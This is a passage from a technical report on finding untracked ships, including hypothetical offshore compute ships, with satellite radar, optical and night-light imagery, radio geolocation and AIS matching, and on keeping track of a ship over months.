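A CFAR detector finds objects by comparing brightness, so it also flags rocks, oil platforms and wind turbines. It needs a separate step to estimate a ship's length or type. A neural network trained on labeled examples can detect ships, distinguish them from other bright objects, and estimate their length and type together. Until recently there were few labeled examples, partly because dark vessels do not report what they are.

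The xView3 dataset was an attempt to fill that gap. Paolo, Lin and colleagues collected 991 Sentinel-1 images from European waters and West Africa and labeled 243,018 objects in them. Some labels came from matching the images with AIS, and others from people who inspected the images. The manual labels were necessary because a network trained only on AIS matches would have no examples of dark vessels. The United States Defense Innovation Unit and Global Fishing Watch then ran a public competition from August to November 2021, and more than 2,000 people took part.

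The organizers tested the entries on images that the competitors had not seen. They scored most tasks with F1, which combines the share of real objects that a program finds with the share of its detections that are real. A perfect score is 1. A program that found 77% of the objects and was right about 77% of its detections would score 0.77.

| Task | Winning entry | Simple reference program |
|---|---|---|
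| Detecting ships and structures | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Detecting them within 2 km of shore | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Telling ships from fixed structures | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Telling fishing vessels from other ships | 0.84 | 0.39 |

Every entry performed poorly near the shore. Rocky coastlines, piers and small islands produce bright echoes, and radar waves that bounce between a ship and nearby structures add false ones. No competitor developed a method specifically for this problem. The winner's estimates of ship length were also off by about 30% on average.

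These scores probably understate how well the programs would find a compute ship in open water. Most vessels in the dataset were shorter than 40 meters, and the winning program did better on larger ones. The organizers also scored the entries against uncertain labels, since more than half of the vessel labels in the whole dataset had only medium confidence. The results still suggest that a ship moored against a rocky coast or beside a pier would be much harder to detect automatically than the same ship at sea.

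The older and newer methods also work well together. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues used a CFAR detector to find candidates and a neural network to reject false ones and estimate lengths. On test images, the network was right 97.5% of the time about whether an object was present, and its length estimates were typically off by 22 meters. To estimate the whole system's false alarm rate, they counted detections without AIS matches in quiet waters where most ships broadcast, and found 5.4 per 10,000 square kilometers, or about 24 in an average scene. Some of these were probably real ships, so the true rate was probably lower.

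### Matching detections with AIS

A radar image captures each point within about a second, but a ship's AIS messages may arrive minutes or hours before or after the image is taken. To match the two, software first estimates where each broadcasting ship was when the satellite took the image. According to *Integration of Automatic Identification System (AIS) Data and Single-Channel Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2019), the usual method is to draw a smooth curve through the reported positions, using the reported speed and heading to shape it. If the reports all come from before the image or all from after it, the software extends the track in a straight line.

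Analysts must also correct for the ship's own movement. SAR works out positions along the satellite's path from small changes in frequency, and a ship that is moving toward or away from the satellite adds a change of its own. The software then puts the ship in the wrong place. The size of the shift is:

shift = distance to the ship × radial speed ÷ satellite speed

Radial speed is the part of the ship's motion toward or away from the satellite. Suppose a cargo ship travels at 12 knots, or 6.2 meters a second, at right angles to the satellite's path and away from it. The radar beam points down at a slant, so only about 3.7 meters a second of that speed lies along the line of sight. At a distance of 850 km and a satellite speed of 7.7 km a second, the ship's shift in the image is 850,000 × 3.7 ÷ 7,700, or about 410 meters. That is four times the length of a 100-meter ship, enough to confuse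 it with a neighbor in a busy shipping lane. A ship at anchor has almost no shift.

The speed used in this correction normally comes from AIS. For ships that are not broadcasting, researchers have tried to measure speed from the radar data alone. The 2019 study estimated it from ships' wakes and the frequency of their radar echoes in images of the Gulf of Naples, and brought radar and AIS positions to within 150 meters of each other. Azcueta and colleagues tested a special mode in which Sentinel-1C and Sentinel-1D treat the two halves of the antenna as separate receivers. For 12 ships off southern Africa, the radial speeds measured this way differed from AIS by 0.1 ± 0.3 meters a second. An error of 0.3 meters a second would shift a ship's estimated position by about 33 meters. ESA has not yet decided whether to make the method a regular product.

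The last step is to decide which AIS track belongs to which detection. Choosing the nearest track works in empty seas but can fail in crowded ones or when the AIS reports are old. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, developed a method based on how ships move. They used about 10 billion AIS positions to make 1,296 maps of probable positions, one for each combination of six ship types, six speeds and various lengths of time since the last report. One map, for example, shows where tugs are likely to be ten minutes after reporting a speed of 10 knots.

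For each broadcasting ship, the method combines two maps of where the ship probably was, one based on its last report before the image and the other on its first report after it. It then scores each pair of a ship and a radar detection by the probability density, per square kilometer, that the ship was at the detection's location. It accepts the highest-scoring pair as a match, removes that ship and detection from the list, and repeats with the rest.

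A low score could mean that the radar detected a different vessel. Kroodsma and colleagues accept a match only if the broadcasting ship is a better explanation than an unknown vessel or a false alarm. The condition is p × d > u × d + f, where p is the score, d is the probability that the radar detects a vessel of that kind, u is the number of non-broadcasting vessels per square kilometer and f is the number of false alarms per square kilometer. They chose a threshold of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, or one vessel per 40,000 square kilometers.

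With this threshold, a silent ship quickly becomes hard to match. After seven and a half hours, a ship capable of 12 knots could be anywhere within 166 km of its last reported position, an area of about 87,000 square kilometers. If it was equally likely to be at any point in that area, its score would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, too low for a match. Most ships hold a fairly steady course, so the real maps are more concentrated. But for a ship that stopped broadcasting several days earlier, position alone would rarely be enough to connect a radar detection with its last AIS message.

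### Why an unmatched detection is not yet a dark vessel

Kroodsma and colleagues tested their method on 24 images from the Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2, taken over tuna fishing grounds in the Indian and Pacific Oceans in 2019 and early 2020. The images contained 493 detections, of which 391 matched a broadcasting vessel and 102 did not. Only nine of the likely matches were ambiguous. The waters were remote and had little other traffic, so the result is close to the best that matching can achieve.

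An unmatched detection may be a rock, a piece of ice or an oil platform missing from the charts, rather than a vessel. Bright objects can also produce "ghosts" elsewhere in the image, because the radar samples the scene in pulses and can assign part of an echo to the wrong position. On Sentinel-1, the ghosts appear about 5 km from the real object, along the satellite's path. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues removed about 120,000 suspected ghosts, 0.5% of their detections. They also excluded places where traffic on coastal roads and bridges could appear to be in the water, since a vehicle moving at more than 100 km an hour can show up over a kilometer from the road.

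A real vessel may also lack a match because AIS reception was poor, because it is exempt from AIS, or because it turned sharply between reports and the software estimated its position wrongly. An analyst can rule out some of these explanations by checking whether AIS signals from nearby ships were being received reliably, whether the object also appears in older images, and how large it is.

A list of unmatched detections also leaves out vessels that the radar missed. In the RADARSAT-2 images, which had pixels of about 40 meters, the radar detected around 20% of vessels 20 meters long and above 90% of those 60 meters long. Kroodsma and colleagues used these rates to estimate how many dark vessels had escaped both radar and AIS. They concluded that 32 to 40% of fishing vessels in the Indian Ocean area were not broadcasting, compared with 10 to 12% in the Pacific area. Judging by fishing registers,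 the dark vessels in the Indian Ocean probably belonged mainly to the fleets of Taiwan and the Seychelles, but the researchers could not identify individual vessels.

They also calculated that about 70 such images a week could cover half of the world's longline tuna fishing, because fishing boats gather in a small part of the ocean. A compute ship would not have to stay there. One wide radar image covers less than 0.1% of the ocean, so searching the whole ocean once would take more than a thousand images.

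### A global count of untracked ships

In the largest application of these methods, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues mapped ships and offshore structures from 2017 to 2021. They compared about 753,000 Sentinel-1 images with 53 billion AIS messages. The images covered a little over 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, but this area contained more than 75% of industrial activity at sea. They detected vessels 23.1 million times, equivalent to about 63,300 vessels present at any moment.

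To measure how many vessels the radar missed, the researchers checked whether the software had found ships that sent an AIS position within two minutes of an image. It detected more than 95% of vessels over 50 meters long and about 80% of those between 25 and 50 meters. Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly lower figures, above 90% for vessels of 50 meters or more and above 70% for 25-meter vessels. Detection fell steeply below 25 meters, and the system missed most vessels under 15 meters. A 100-meter compute ship in open water would therefore almost certainly be detected if one of these images covered it.

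Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, nor was 21–30% of the activity of other vessels, mainly transport and energy ships. Some of the untracked fishing was in places where AIS had shown almost none. West of the Korean Peninsula, for example, they found the world's highest density of fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019, about 40 per 1,000 square kilometers. Activity there peaked each May, when China bans fishing in its own waters.

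Each range mainly reflects uncertainty about which untracked vessels were fishing. A radar image rarely shows this directly, so a neural network estimated it from the vessel's length and surroundings, such as water depth, distance from port and nearby traffic. The network was right about 90% of the time on vessels whose type was known. The researchers then varied the assumed proportion of fishing vessels. Of the roughly 30,000 untracked vessels present at any moment, the network classified 77% as fishing under one assumption and 63% under another.

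These percentages include exempt vessels and vessels whose broadcasts no receiver picked up, so they don't measure how many crews were hiding. Most of the untracked transport and energy ships were in Asia, in areas with poor satellite reception, and many may have been broadcasting normally. On every other continent, less than 20% of these ships were untracked. The study also covered little of the open ocean, where Sentinel-1 took few suitable images, and excluded everything within 1 km of the shore.

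For inspectors, the number of other untracked ships matters as much as the detection rate. The figures imply that about 7,000 to 11,000 untracked vessels other than fishing boats were present at any moment in the area covered, and a compute ship that turned off its transponder there would be added to that number. Inspectors could narrow the list by length, since many of these vessels are much smaller than 100 meters. Location would also help, because half of all vessel activity took place in less than 3% of the area, and a large ship that wasn't broadcasting would be easier to notice elsewhere.

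The researchers deleted objects that appeared in the same place in repeated images, to avoid counting oil platforms and wind turbines as ships. They acknowledge that this also deleted vessels anchored for long periods. The count could therefore have left out a compute ship, such as a barge moored in one position for six months.

A compute ship that stays in place might still appear in the study's separate map of offshore structures, which listed about 28,000 structures by the end of 2021. The researchers made this map by taking the median brightness of each pixel across all images from a six-month period, which removes passing ships but keeps objects that stay in place for most of the period. A firmly moored barge would probably appear as a new structure, and inspectors could compare it with records of permitted platforms and wind farms. A ship on a single anchor might not appear, because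 it swings around and would fall on different pixels in different images. Inspectors looking for compute ships would need to keep a list of large stationary objects instead of filtering them out.

### Estimating tonnage and combining sensors

International rules on AIS depend on gross tonnage, which radar cannot measure directly. Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate it in *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets*, so that software could flag only ships that have to broadcast. Their neural network estimates a ship's length, width and type from the radar image. A second program then finds ships of similar dimensions and type in a table of about 8,000 vessels and uses their tonnages to predict the ship's own.

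The method estimates tonnage well when the ship's dimensions are accurate. On a small set of images with 10-meter pixels, the average tonnage error was 14% when the researchers supplied each ship's true length and width. When the network had to estimate them from the image, it was off by an average of about 18% in each dimension, which raised the tonnage error to 58%. The network recognized only three types of ship: general cargo ships, bulk carriers and fishing vessels.

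Errors of that size matter for ships near the legal limits of 300 and 500 gross tonnage, but they would matter much less for a 100-meter cargo ship. If its true gross tonnage were 4,000, an estimate 58% too low would still be about 1,700, well above both limits. But the software could not determine whether the ship was exempt as a naval auxiliary.

*Dark VesselNet* (Sharma, 2026) describes a design for a program that combines Sentinel-1 radar images, photographs from ESA's Sentinel-2 satellites and ships' AIS tracks. The program records which sensors were available in each case, so that it does not treat a missing photograph as a photograph of empty sea. It is also meant to give an analyst the evidence behind each alert, including the radar detection, the candidate AIS tracks and any gap in them. Sharma presents it as a way to decide which cases people should review first, since sensor data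 cannot establish a crew's intent.

So far, the only evidence for this design comes from software checks. Fifteen tests confirm, for instance, that the program calculates distances correctly and flags a gap that would require an impossible speed. Sharma has not measured how many dark vessels the program finds or how often it is wrong, and proposes using the xView3 data as the main test.

Sentinel-1C and Sentinel-1D, already in orbit, carry AIS receivers alongside their radar, according to ESA's *Sentinel-1D reaches orbit on Ariane 6*. A ship's message can therefore arrive at almost the same time as its radar echo, which reduces error when analysts estimate the ship's position. If the satellite receives messages from other ships in the area but none from a large hull in the same image, poor coverage is a less likely explanation for the missing message. In crowded waters, however, overlapping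 messages could still hide the signal of a ship that was broadcasting normally.

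## Daylight, night-light and radio-signal satellites

Wide radar images rarely reveal a ship's identity, but other kinds of satellite can supply some of the missing information. Optical satellites photograph ships by day, low-light cameras detect their lights at night, and radio receivers in orbit can locate their navigation radars.

### Photographs in daylight

An optical satellite records the sunlight that a ship and the surrounding water reflect. Water absorbs most near-infrared light, so at those wavelengths a ship usually appears as a bright patch on a dark background. Pixel size determines how much more an analyst can learn about the ship. The table shows how many pixels a cargo ship 100 meters long and 20 meters wide would cover at three common resolutions.

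| Pixel size | Example | Pixels on the ship | What an analyst can usually tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2 | 20 | that a ship is there, its approximate length and heading |
| 3 m | PlanetScope | about 220 | length and width, often the general type |
| 30 cm | WorldView-3 | about 22,000 | cranes, hatches, funnel and other deck features |

At 10 meters per pixel, a standard 12-meter shipping container is only about one pixel long and merges with the deck around it. At 3 meters it is a streak four pixels long, so an analyst might recognize rows of containers. At 30 centimeters it covers about 40 pixels by 8, and the analyst can count the containers and notice if one has moved.

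Even the sharpest commercial images rarely show a ship's name, because crews paint it on the sides and stern, which are hard to view from above. International rules also require a permanent IMO number on the outside of the hull or deckhouse, but its characters can be as small as 20 centimeters high, which is less than one pixel. Analysts therefore identify a ship by comparing its deck with older photographs of known ships. Ships built to the same plans can be hard to tell apart.

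Cloud and darkness block these cameras. Clouds cover about 70% of the ocean at any moment. If each attempt to photograph a ship had an independent 30% chance of clear sky, the chance of at least one clear image would be 83% after five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵) and 97% after ten. Cloudy weather can last for days, so the real chance over a short period is lower. Over six months, however, daily attempts would produce about 55 clear images. Sun glint can also hide a ship in bright water. Sharma therefore recommends using photographs to support alerts when available, but not requiring one for every alert.

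### Why the finest images need a cue

A satellite that takes images at 30-centimeter resolution covers a strip only about 13 km wide. If analysts lost track of a ship a day ago and it can travel at 12 knots, it could now be anywhere within 533 km, an area of about 890,000 square kilometers. Photographing all of it would take roughly 5,300 images of 13 by 13 km, and the ship would keep moving while the satellite took them.

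A recent detection by another sensor, which analysts call a cue, greatly reduces the area to search. If radar located the same ship an hour ago, it is within about 22 km of that position, and nine images would cover the area. If the ship is at anchor, one image is enough, and the satellite can try again on each pass until the sky clears. In the *Ginza* case, the antenna at Kerch provided the cue.

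Satellites with coarser resolution can search for ships without a cue, but mainly near land. Sentinel-2 photographs most coasts about every five days, and Planet's fleet of small satellites photographs them almost daily at 3-meter resolution. Neither routinely covers the open ocean. A compute ship near a coast would therefore appear in many archived photographs, while one far from land might not appear in any until somebody ordered an image.

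### Lamps at night

At night, optical satellites mostly detect ships' own lights, according to the literature survey *Vessel detection and classification from spaceborne optical images*. The main instrument, the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS), flies on three American weather satellites. Its day/night band is a sensitive camera that meteorologists use to observe clouds by moonlight. Each pixel is 742 meters across, so a 100-meter ship fills less than 0.4% of one. The ship shows up only if its lamps make the whole pixel stand out from the dark sea.

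Such large pixels allow wide coverage. Each satellite images the whole world every night between about 1 and 4 a.m. local time, according to *Night Lights*, a guide from the maritime monitoring service Skylight. Detections reach users about two to two and a half hours later. The satellites follow one another, so a lit vessel may appear several times in a night, which can reveal its course.

Christopher Elvidge and his colleagues developed the standard method for finding boats in these images. Their program looks for spikes, which are single pixels much brighter than their neighbors. It takes the logarithm of the brightness, evens out the noise across the image, and finds the median of the three-by-three block around each pixel. It then subtracts these medians from the original image. One very bright pixel hardly changes the median of nine, so the subtraction leaves a large value at a lone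 boat. It leaves almost nothing across the broad glow of a city, where neighboring pixels have similar values.

The program then rates each spike's height and sharpness. A blurred spike suggests that cloud has scattered the light. The program also has to separate boats from other bright points, such as gas flares on oil platforms, which emit strongly in the infrared, while electric lamps rarely do. Some errors remain. *A comprehensive global mapping of offshore lighting* (Elvidge, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) includes a map of detections over several years that shows air routes across the North Atlantic, because moonlit aircraft set off the detector.

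### Which ships are bright enough

The method works well for detecting fishing fleets that use light to attract their catch, especially squid fleets in Asia. Some of these boats carry more than 100,000 watts of lamps, according to *Cross Matching of VIIRS Boat Detection and Vessel Monitoring System Tracks*. A compute ship could use a hundred times as much electricity and be no brighter than an ordinary cargo ship, because its chips produce heat and almost no visible light.

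The best test of what VIIRS picks up comes from Indonesia, which requires fishing vessels with a gross tonnage above 30 to report their positions to the government. *Cross-Matching VIIRS Boat Detections with Vessel Monitoring System Tracks in Indonesia* (2019) compared 32 months of these reports from more than 3,600 vessels with VIIRS detections. It calculated where each vessel was when the satellite passed and counted a match if a detection lay within 700 meters and 5 seconds.

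In 96% of the matches, the vessel was fishing, so vessels under way with ordinary lights seldom appeared. Squid boats and purse seiners, which encircle schools of fish with a net, matched often, while trawlers, gillnetters and tuna longliners rarely did. Satellite detections outnumbered the vessels in the reporting system by nine to one, which suggests that most came from boats too small to be required to report.

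Cargo ships at anchor can also be bright enough to detect. In the data of Elvidge and colleagues, the anchorages near Singapore show 50 to 70 detections a night in 2012 and about 100 at later peaks. The study does not report how many ships lay at anchor, so these counts do not give a detection rate. The international collision regulations require an anchored vessel of 100 meters or more to light its decks with its working lamps. An anchored compute ship of that length would have some chance of being detected if it complied, and would be breaking a safety rule if it stayed dark.

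A ship that stayed lit in one place for months would be easier to notice than one detected on a single night. Elvidge and colleagues found that individual grid cells in fishing grounds usually had a detection on less than 1% of nights, while fixed platforms often stood out within a single month of data. Like a platform, a moored ship would produce repeated detections in the same cell or its neighbors. Its swing around the anchor would matter less than in radar images because the pixels are larger. Inspectors could then compare the location with lists of platforms and known anchorages.

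### Moonlight and cloud

Moonlight makes the method much less sensitive. On dark nights, Elvidge and colleagues' program can set its detection threshold just above the camera's own noise. Under a bright moon, that threshold would flag vast numbers of moonlit clouds, so the program checks the image against an infrared image of the clouds and raises the threshold where necessary. It also raises the threshold where the sea may reflect moonlight toward the satellite. The higher threshold removes false alarms but also misses faint boats.

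*Estimation of VIIRS Cloud Transparency for the Indonesian Fishing Fleet* (Baugh and Elvidge, 2019) reports that detections in Indonesia rise and fall with the lunar cycle and peak at new moon. Skylight discards many possible vessels around full moon to limit false alarms. A drop in detections at that time therefore does not mean that boats have left. This is a modest problem for a six-month search, which includes about six new moons.

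Cloud interferes less with night-light detection than with daytime photographs. Thin cloud scatters a boat's lamplight but lets it through, so the boat may still appear as a larger, blurred spot. Thick cloud can hide it completely. At high latitudes, the method also can't be used for part of each summer because the nights never get dark.

A night-light detection does not identify the vessel. One pixel may contain several boats, and according to Global Fishing Watch's *Frequently Asked Questions*, some detections are large vessels that are not fishing and others are false alarms. Global Fishing Watch therefore matches the detections with AIS reports, much as analysts do with radar detections.

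### Four sensors in North Korean waters

The best-known study to combine these methods is *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea* by Park, Lee and colleagues (2020). United Nations sanctions adopted in 2017 barred North Korea from selling fishing rights, but large foreign fleets continued to catch squid in its waters. Park and colleagues used AIS, radar satellites, optical satellites and VIIRS to count the vessels.

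AIS gave tracks for the minority of vessels that broadcast, and radar detected large metal hulls. The 3-meter-resolution photographs showed little detail on each boat, but they were useful because many of the vessels were pair trawlers, which travel side by side towing one net between them. A neural network could search for that pattern. Other vessels fished with bright lamps, and VIIRS was the best sensor for finding them.

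| Year | Pair trawlers | Vessels with bright lamps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 796 | 108 | 904 |
| 2018 | 588 | 130 | 718 |

Park and colleagues concluded that these vessels came from China. They also estimated that about 3,000 small North Korean boats fished in Russian waters in 2018, most of them illegally. Global Fishing Watch's *A 2020 Analysis* describes the activity as one of the largest known cases of illegal fishing and reports that it declined in 2020. Other illegal fishing vessels also rarely broadcast AIS. Kroodsma and colleagues note that only a handful of the few hundred on the international list of such vessels did so in 2020 and 2021.

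The study shows that combining sensors with different weaknesses can establish the size, type and origin of a dark fleet without identifying every vessel. The researchers were also looking for hundreds of boats doing the same thing, which gave them a pattern to search for and many chances to find it. A single compute ship might look like any other cargo ship and do nothing as distinctive as trawling in a pair.

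### Locating a ship's radar

Ships also reveal their positions when they transmit. Most large ships use a navigation radar to avoid collisions, and satellites can receive its pulses. The international safety convention requires a radar operating near 9 GHz on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more, and normally a second radar on those of 3,000 or more. Locating a transmitter from its signals, called radio-frequency geolocation, works day or night and through cloud. It can also locate a ship's AIS transponder and so expose a false position that the transponder is broadcasting.

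One method compares what two or more satellites receive. Suppose two satellites fly one behind the other, 100 km apart, and a ship lies off to one side, 800 km from each. A pulse reaches both at the same instant. If the ship were farther forward, the pulse would reach the leading satellite first. Near this position, a timing error causes an error along the satellites' path of about:

position error = speed of light × timing error × distance to ship ÷ distance between satellites

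Radio waves travel 30 meters in a tenth of a microsecond, so a timing error of that size would shift the estimated position by 30 × 800 ÷ 100, or 240 meters. Satellites flying farther apart would give a more accurate position with the same clocks.

The difference in frequency helps to fix the ship's distance to the side. The leading satellite is moving away from the ship and receives a slightly lower frequency, while the following one is approaching and receives a slightly higher one. The difference is:

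frequency difference = radar frequency × (satellite speed ÷ speed of light) × (distance between satellites ÷ distance to ship)

For a 9.4 GHz radar and satellites moving at 7.6 km a second, the frequency difference is about 30,000 Hz. It would be 37 Hz smaller if the ship were one kilometer farther away, so the receivers must measure frequency to within a few tens of hertz to place the ship within a kilometer.

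These two measurements leave two possible positions, one on each side of the satellites' path. A third satellite flying off to one side can show which is correct. The ship's movement also shifts the measured frequencies. A moored ship doesn't cause this error, but if a ship is traveling at 12 knots parallel to the satellites' path, the estimated distance will be wrong by about 650 meters unless analysts correct for its speed.

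### Claimed accuracy and a simulated test

Two companies, HawkEye 360 and Unseenlabs, sell such detections. According to the specifications that Grimm and colleagues quote, Unseenlabs claims an accuracy of about 1 kilometer under the best conditions, a new observation about every three hours, and coverage of up to 300,000 square kilometers per satellite pass. That is about seven times the area of an average Sentinel-1 scene. Neither company gives the public access to its data, so outside researchers have little to check these claims against.

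Grimm and colleagues therefore made artificial radio detections from the AIS tracks of cargo ships off the United States and tested whether software could match each detection with the right ship. They added random errors averaging 1 km. Under their error model, about 54% of detections fall within 1 km of the ship and about 96% within 2 km. The study shows how useful the data would be if the claimed accuracy were true, but it cannot show whether the claim is true.

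Grimm and colleagues' software first discarded every ship that had not reported a position within 6 km and three hours of the detection. This left only the correct ship as a candidate for 10,903 of the 17,081 detections. The other 6,178 detections had two to nine candidates each, and the researchers used 4,942 of these detections to compare several ways of choosing between the candidates.

| Method | Correct ship chosen |
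|---|---|
| Random choice | 41% |
| Nearest track, ignoring time | 63% |
| Best version of the statistical model | 86% |
| Nearest track, counting distance and time | 90% |

The statistical model was a pair hidden Markov model, which scores how well two sequences fit together, in this case a whole AIS track and one radio detection. The simpler winning method added the distance divided by 6 km to the time difference divided by three hours, and chose the track with the lowest total. A ship 1 km away at the time of detection would score 0.17. One that had passed 200 meters away two hours earlier would score 0.70, so the method would choose the first ship even though the second came closer.

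Grimm and colleagues then removed a fifth of the ships from the AIS data to imitate dark vessels. About 70% of the detections from these ships had no broadcasting ship close enough to be a possible match, so software could flag them immediately. The rest were close to another ship's track and could be mistaken for that ship. Given one of these harder detections and one from a broadcasting ship, the winning method would rate the broadcasting ship's detection as the better match to a track about 90% of the time.

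Real data would probably be harder to match. The simulation had no missed detections or false alarms, and it used only tracks without long gaps. Grimm and colleagues also removed ships that averaged less than 5 km an hour, so the test provides little evidence of how well matching would work for an anchored compute ship. Crowded anchorages would be especially difficult, because dozens of ships may lie within the 1 km error.

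Some features of a radio signal can help analysts link detections from the same transmitter, but they do not reveal which ship carries it. Analysts still need AIS, a photograph or a boarding to identify the ship.

### When the radar is off

If a crew switches off the radar, radio-signal satellites can find the ship only if other equipment is transmitting. But the crew then loses its main means of detecting unlit or silent vessels at night and in fog, and the collision regulations require ships to make proper use of a working radar. Going without radar is most dangerous for a ship moving through traffic, such as a tanker on its way to port. It would be less of a problem for a moored compute ship, especially in clear weather and away from shipping lanes. Navies already train to operate without radar.

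Even occasional radar use could reveal a ship over time. If the three-hour interval held everywhere, satellites would pass about 1,450 times in six months. A ship that ran its radar 1% of the time, or about 15 minutes a day, would be transmitting during about 15 of those passes. This assumes the radar's use is unrelated to the timing of the passes, and the satellites might not detect the signal every time.

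### Comparing the sensors

The following table applies to a cargo ship about 100 meters long. It covers detection and identification, not confirmation of what the ship carries.

| Sensor | How often it observes | Can it detect the ship? | Can it identify the ship? | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | every few seconds to minutes, where receivers are in range | yes, if the crew broadcasts | yes, if the identity is true | transponder off, false data, poor reception |
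| Wide radar image (Sentinel-1) | every few days near many coasts, seldom in the open ocean | almost always in open water | no, gives approximate length | clutter near shore, little ocean coverage |
| Fine radar image (TerraSAR-X) | on request | yes, within a small area | sometimes, from its structure | needs a cue |
| 10 m photograph | about every five days near coasts | usually | no | cloud, darkness, glint |
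| 3 m photograph | almost daily near coasts | yes | rarely, gives general type | cloud, darkness, glint |
| 30 cm photograph | on request | yes, within a small area | often, if a reference image exists | needs a cue, cloud, darkness |
| Night lights (VIIRS) | every night | only if brightly lit | no | dim lamps, moonlight, thick cloud |
| Radio-frequency geolocation | about every three hours, as claimed | only if transmitting | no, but may link signals from one transmitter | radar off, crowded waters |

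## Following one ship for months

A single detection gives inspectors a position that soon goes out of date, and it doesn't show what the ship was doing the day before. A silent cargo ship lying far from port might be waiting for work or for a spare part, but those explanations become less likely if it is still there three months later and has not visited a port. To find that out, analysts have to keep custody of the ship by linking many detections and showing that they all belong to it.

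### How the search area grows

Suppose a ship leaves the place where a satellite last detected it. After *t* hours at a speed of up to *v*, it lies somewhere inside a circle:

search area = π(vt)²

A ship moving at ten knots covers 18.5 km an hour, so after a day it could be anywhere within 444 km of its starting point, an area of about 620,000 square kilometers. Doubling the time quadruples the area. The last column of the table is based on an assumed density, for illustration, of one other ship of similar size and shape per 10,000 square kilometers.

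| Time since last detection | Radius at 10 knots | Search area | Similar ships inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 19 km | 1,100 km² | 0.1 |
| 6 hours | 111 km | 39,000 km² | 4 |
| 1 day | 444 km | 620,000 km² | 62 |
| 3 days | 1,333 km | 5.6 million km² | 560 |

An hour after a ship is last seen, any ship of the right length inside the search circle is probably the right one. Length alone is almost useless after a day, and analysts need a better description of the ship. Coastlines and shipping lanes reduce the area they have to search, but it still grows quickly.

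A moored barge does not move, so its search area does not grow. Analysts only have to check it often enough to notice if it leaves. If a tug tows it away at 5 knots just after one image and the next image comes a day later, the barge could be anywhere within about 155,000 square kilometers, a quarter of the area for the faster ship.

### The chance of finding a ship in repeated passes

Let *p* be the chance that one satellite pass detects the ship. If every pass has the same chance and the passes are independent, the chance of at least one detection in *n* passes is:

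1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a sensor has a 20% chance of detecting the ship on each pass (p = 0.2), its chance of detecting it at least once in 30 daily passes (n = 30) is 1 − 0.8³⁰, or 99.9%.

Maintaining custody of a ship is harder than detecting it once, because custody depends on the longest gap between detections. Under the same assumptions, there is about a 49% chance that the month includes at least ten misses in a row. A ship traveling at 10 knots could cover more than 4,400 km in ten days. Inspectors would therefore be nearly certain to detect a moving ship at some point in the month, but they might well lose it and have to identify it again.

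The assumption of independence also fails, partly because satellite operators plan which areas to image. Besides favoring coasts, Sentinel-1 covers European waters more often than others, according to Global Fishing Watch's *SAR object detections*. Suppose the ship is equally likely to stay in an area where p = 0.4 or in one the satellite never images. The average is still 0.2, but the chance of detecting the ship in 30 passes falls to about 50%, and more passes would barely raise it. Global Fishing Watch publishes the outline of each area it has scanned, so analysts can tell whether a patch of sea was empty or just not imaged.

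Cloud causes a similar problem for optical satellites. If cloudy and clear spells each last about five days, 30 daily passes amount to only about six independent attempts. The chance of at least one detection is then 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%.

An operator can also predict when known satellites will pass overhead, because their orbits are regular. The operator can then schedule activities such as departures and supply deliveries between passes, so they may appear in fewer images than expected from average coverage. The hull of a moored barge, however, remains in view on every pass. Inspectors can reduce the problem by combining sensors that fail for different reasons and by ordering commercial images at irregular times.

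### Recognizing a ship without its transponder

When AIS is off, analysts have to recognize the ship by its size, shape and deck layout. The sharpest images may also show rust and worn paint, which can help distinguish two ships built to the same plans. Over months, these marks are less reliable than the hull's length, because wear changes and a crew can repaint a deck at sea, while lengthening a hull requires a shipyard.

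Computer scientists call this task re-identification. It is especially difficult when matching a photograph to a radar image, because the same deck can look completely different in each. Analysts often have to compare the two, because there are fewer radar satellites than optical ones, but only radar works at night and through cloud.

*Cross-modal Ship Re-Identification via Optical and SAR Imagery* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) introduced the first dataset for testing whether a program can recognize the same ship in photographs and radar images. It covers 449 ships, in photographs with 0.75-meter pixels and radar images with 1-meter pixels. The paper's program converts each image into a list of 768 numbers. During training, it learns to produce similar lists for images of the same ship and different lists for images of different ships. To find a ship again, it ranks the stored images by how close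 their lists are to that of the new image. The program also receives the ship's approximate length and width, because resizing every image to the same dimensions removes that information.

*SDF-Net* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improved on these results with a program that relies more on the ship's structure. A hull is rigid, so its outline, proportions and deck layout stay much the same in both kinds of image, while surface texture does not. The table shows how often the program ranked an image of the correct ship first and how often it ranked one in the top ten.

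| Comparison | Correct ship ranked first | Correct ship in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph against radar images | 35.4% | 86.2% |
| Radar image against photographs | 38.8% | 76.1% |
| Either kind against all images | 69.9% | 88.1% |

The first guess is usually wrong when the sensors differ, so the program could not keep custody by itself. But a list of ten candidates is short enough for a person to check, and the search area would rule out some of them. In one test, Chen and colleagues added only the part of the program that compares structure. The program then found more of the correct images overall but ranked the right ship first slightly less often. They attribute the drop to ships with similar shapes.

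A real search would probably be harder than this test. The test collection contained 88 ships to find and 163 others as distractions, far fewer ships than the world's merchant fleet has. Wang and colleagues mainly photographed anchored ships in ports and canals, and each series of images covered at most a few days. The results therefore do not show how well a program would recognize a ship after several months of wear, or after its crew had rearranged the deck.

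### The CogniSAT-6 test

A simpler method is to look for a ship of the same size in the same place. Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues tested this with CogniSAT-6, a small optical satellite that can analyze its own images (*In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain*, 2026). They used seven pairs of images to test the software on the ground, and the satellite processed three more pairs in orbit.

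The software first finds the vessels in both images and discards those under 60 meters. It then considers every pair of detections within 20 km of each other that differ in size by no more than 30%, and chooses the set of pairs with the best overall fit, using each ship only once. Finally, it keeps only the pairs whose detections are within 1 km of each other and within 20% in size. The method therefore works for ships at anchor but would lose one that had sailed.

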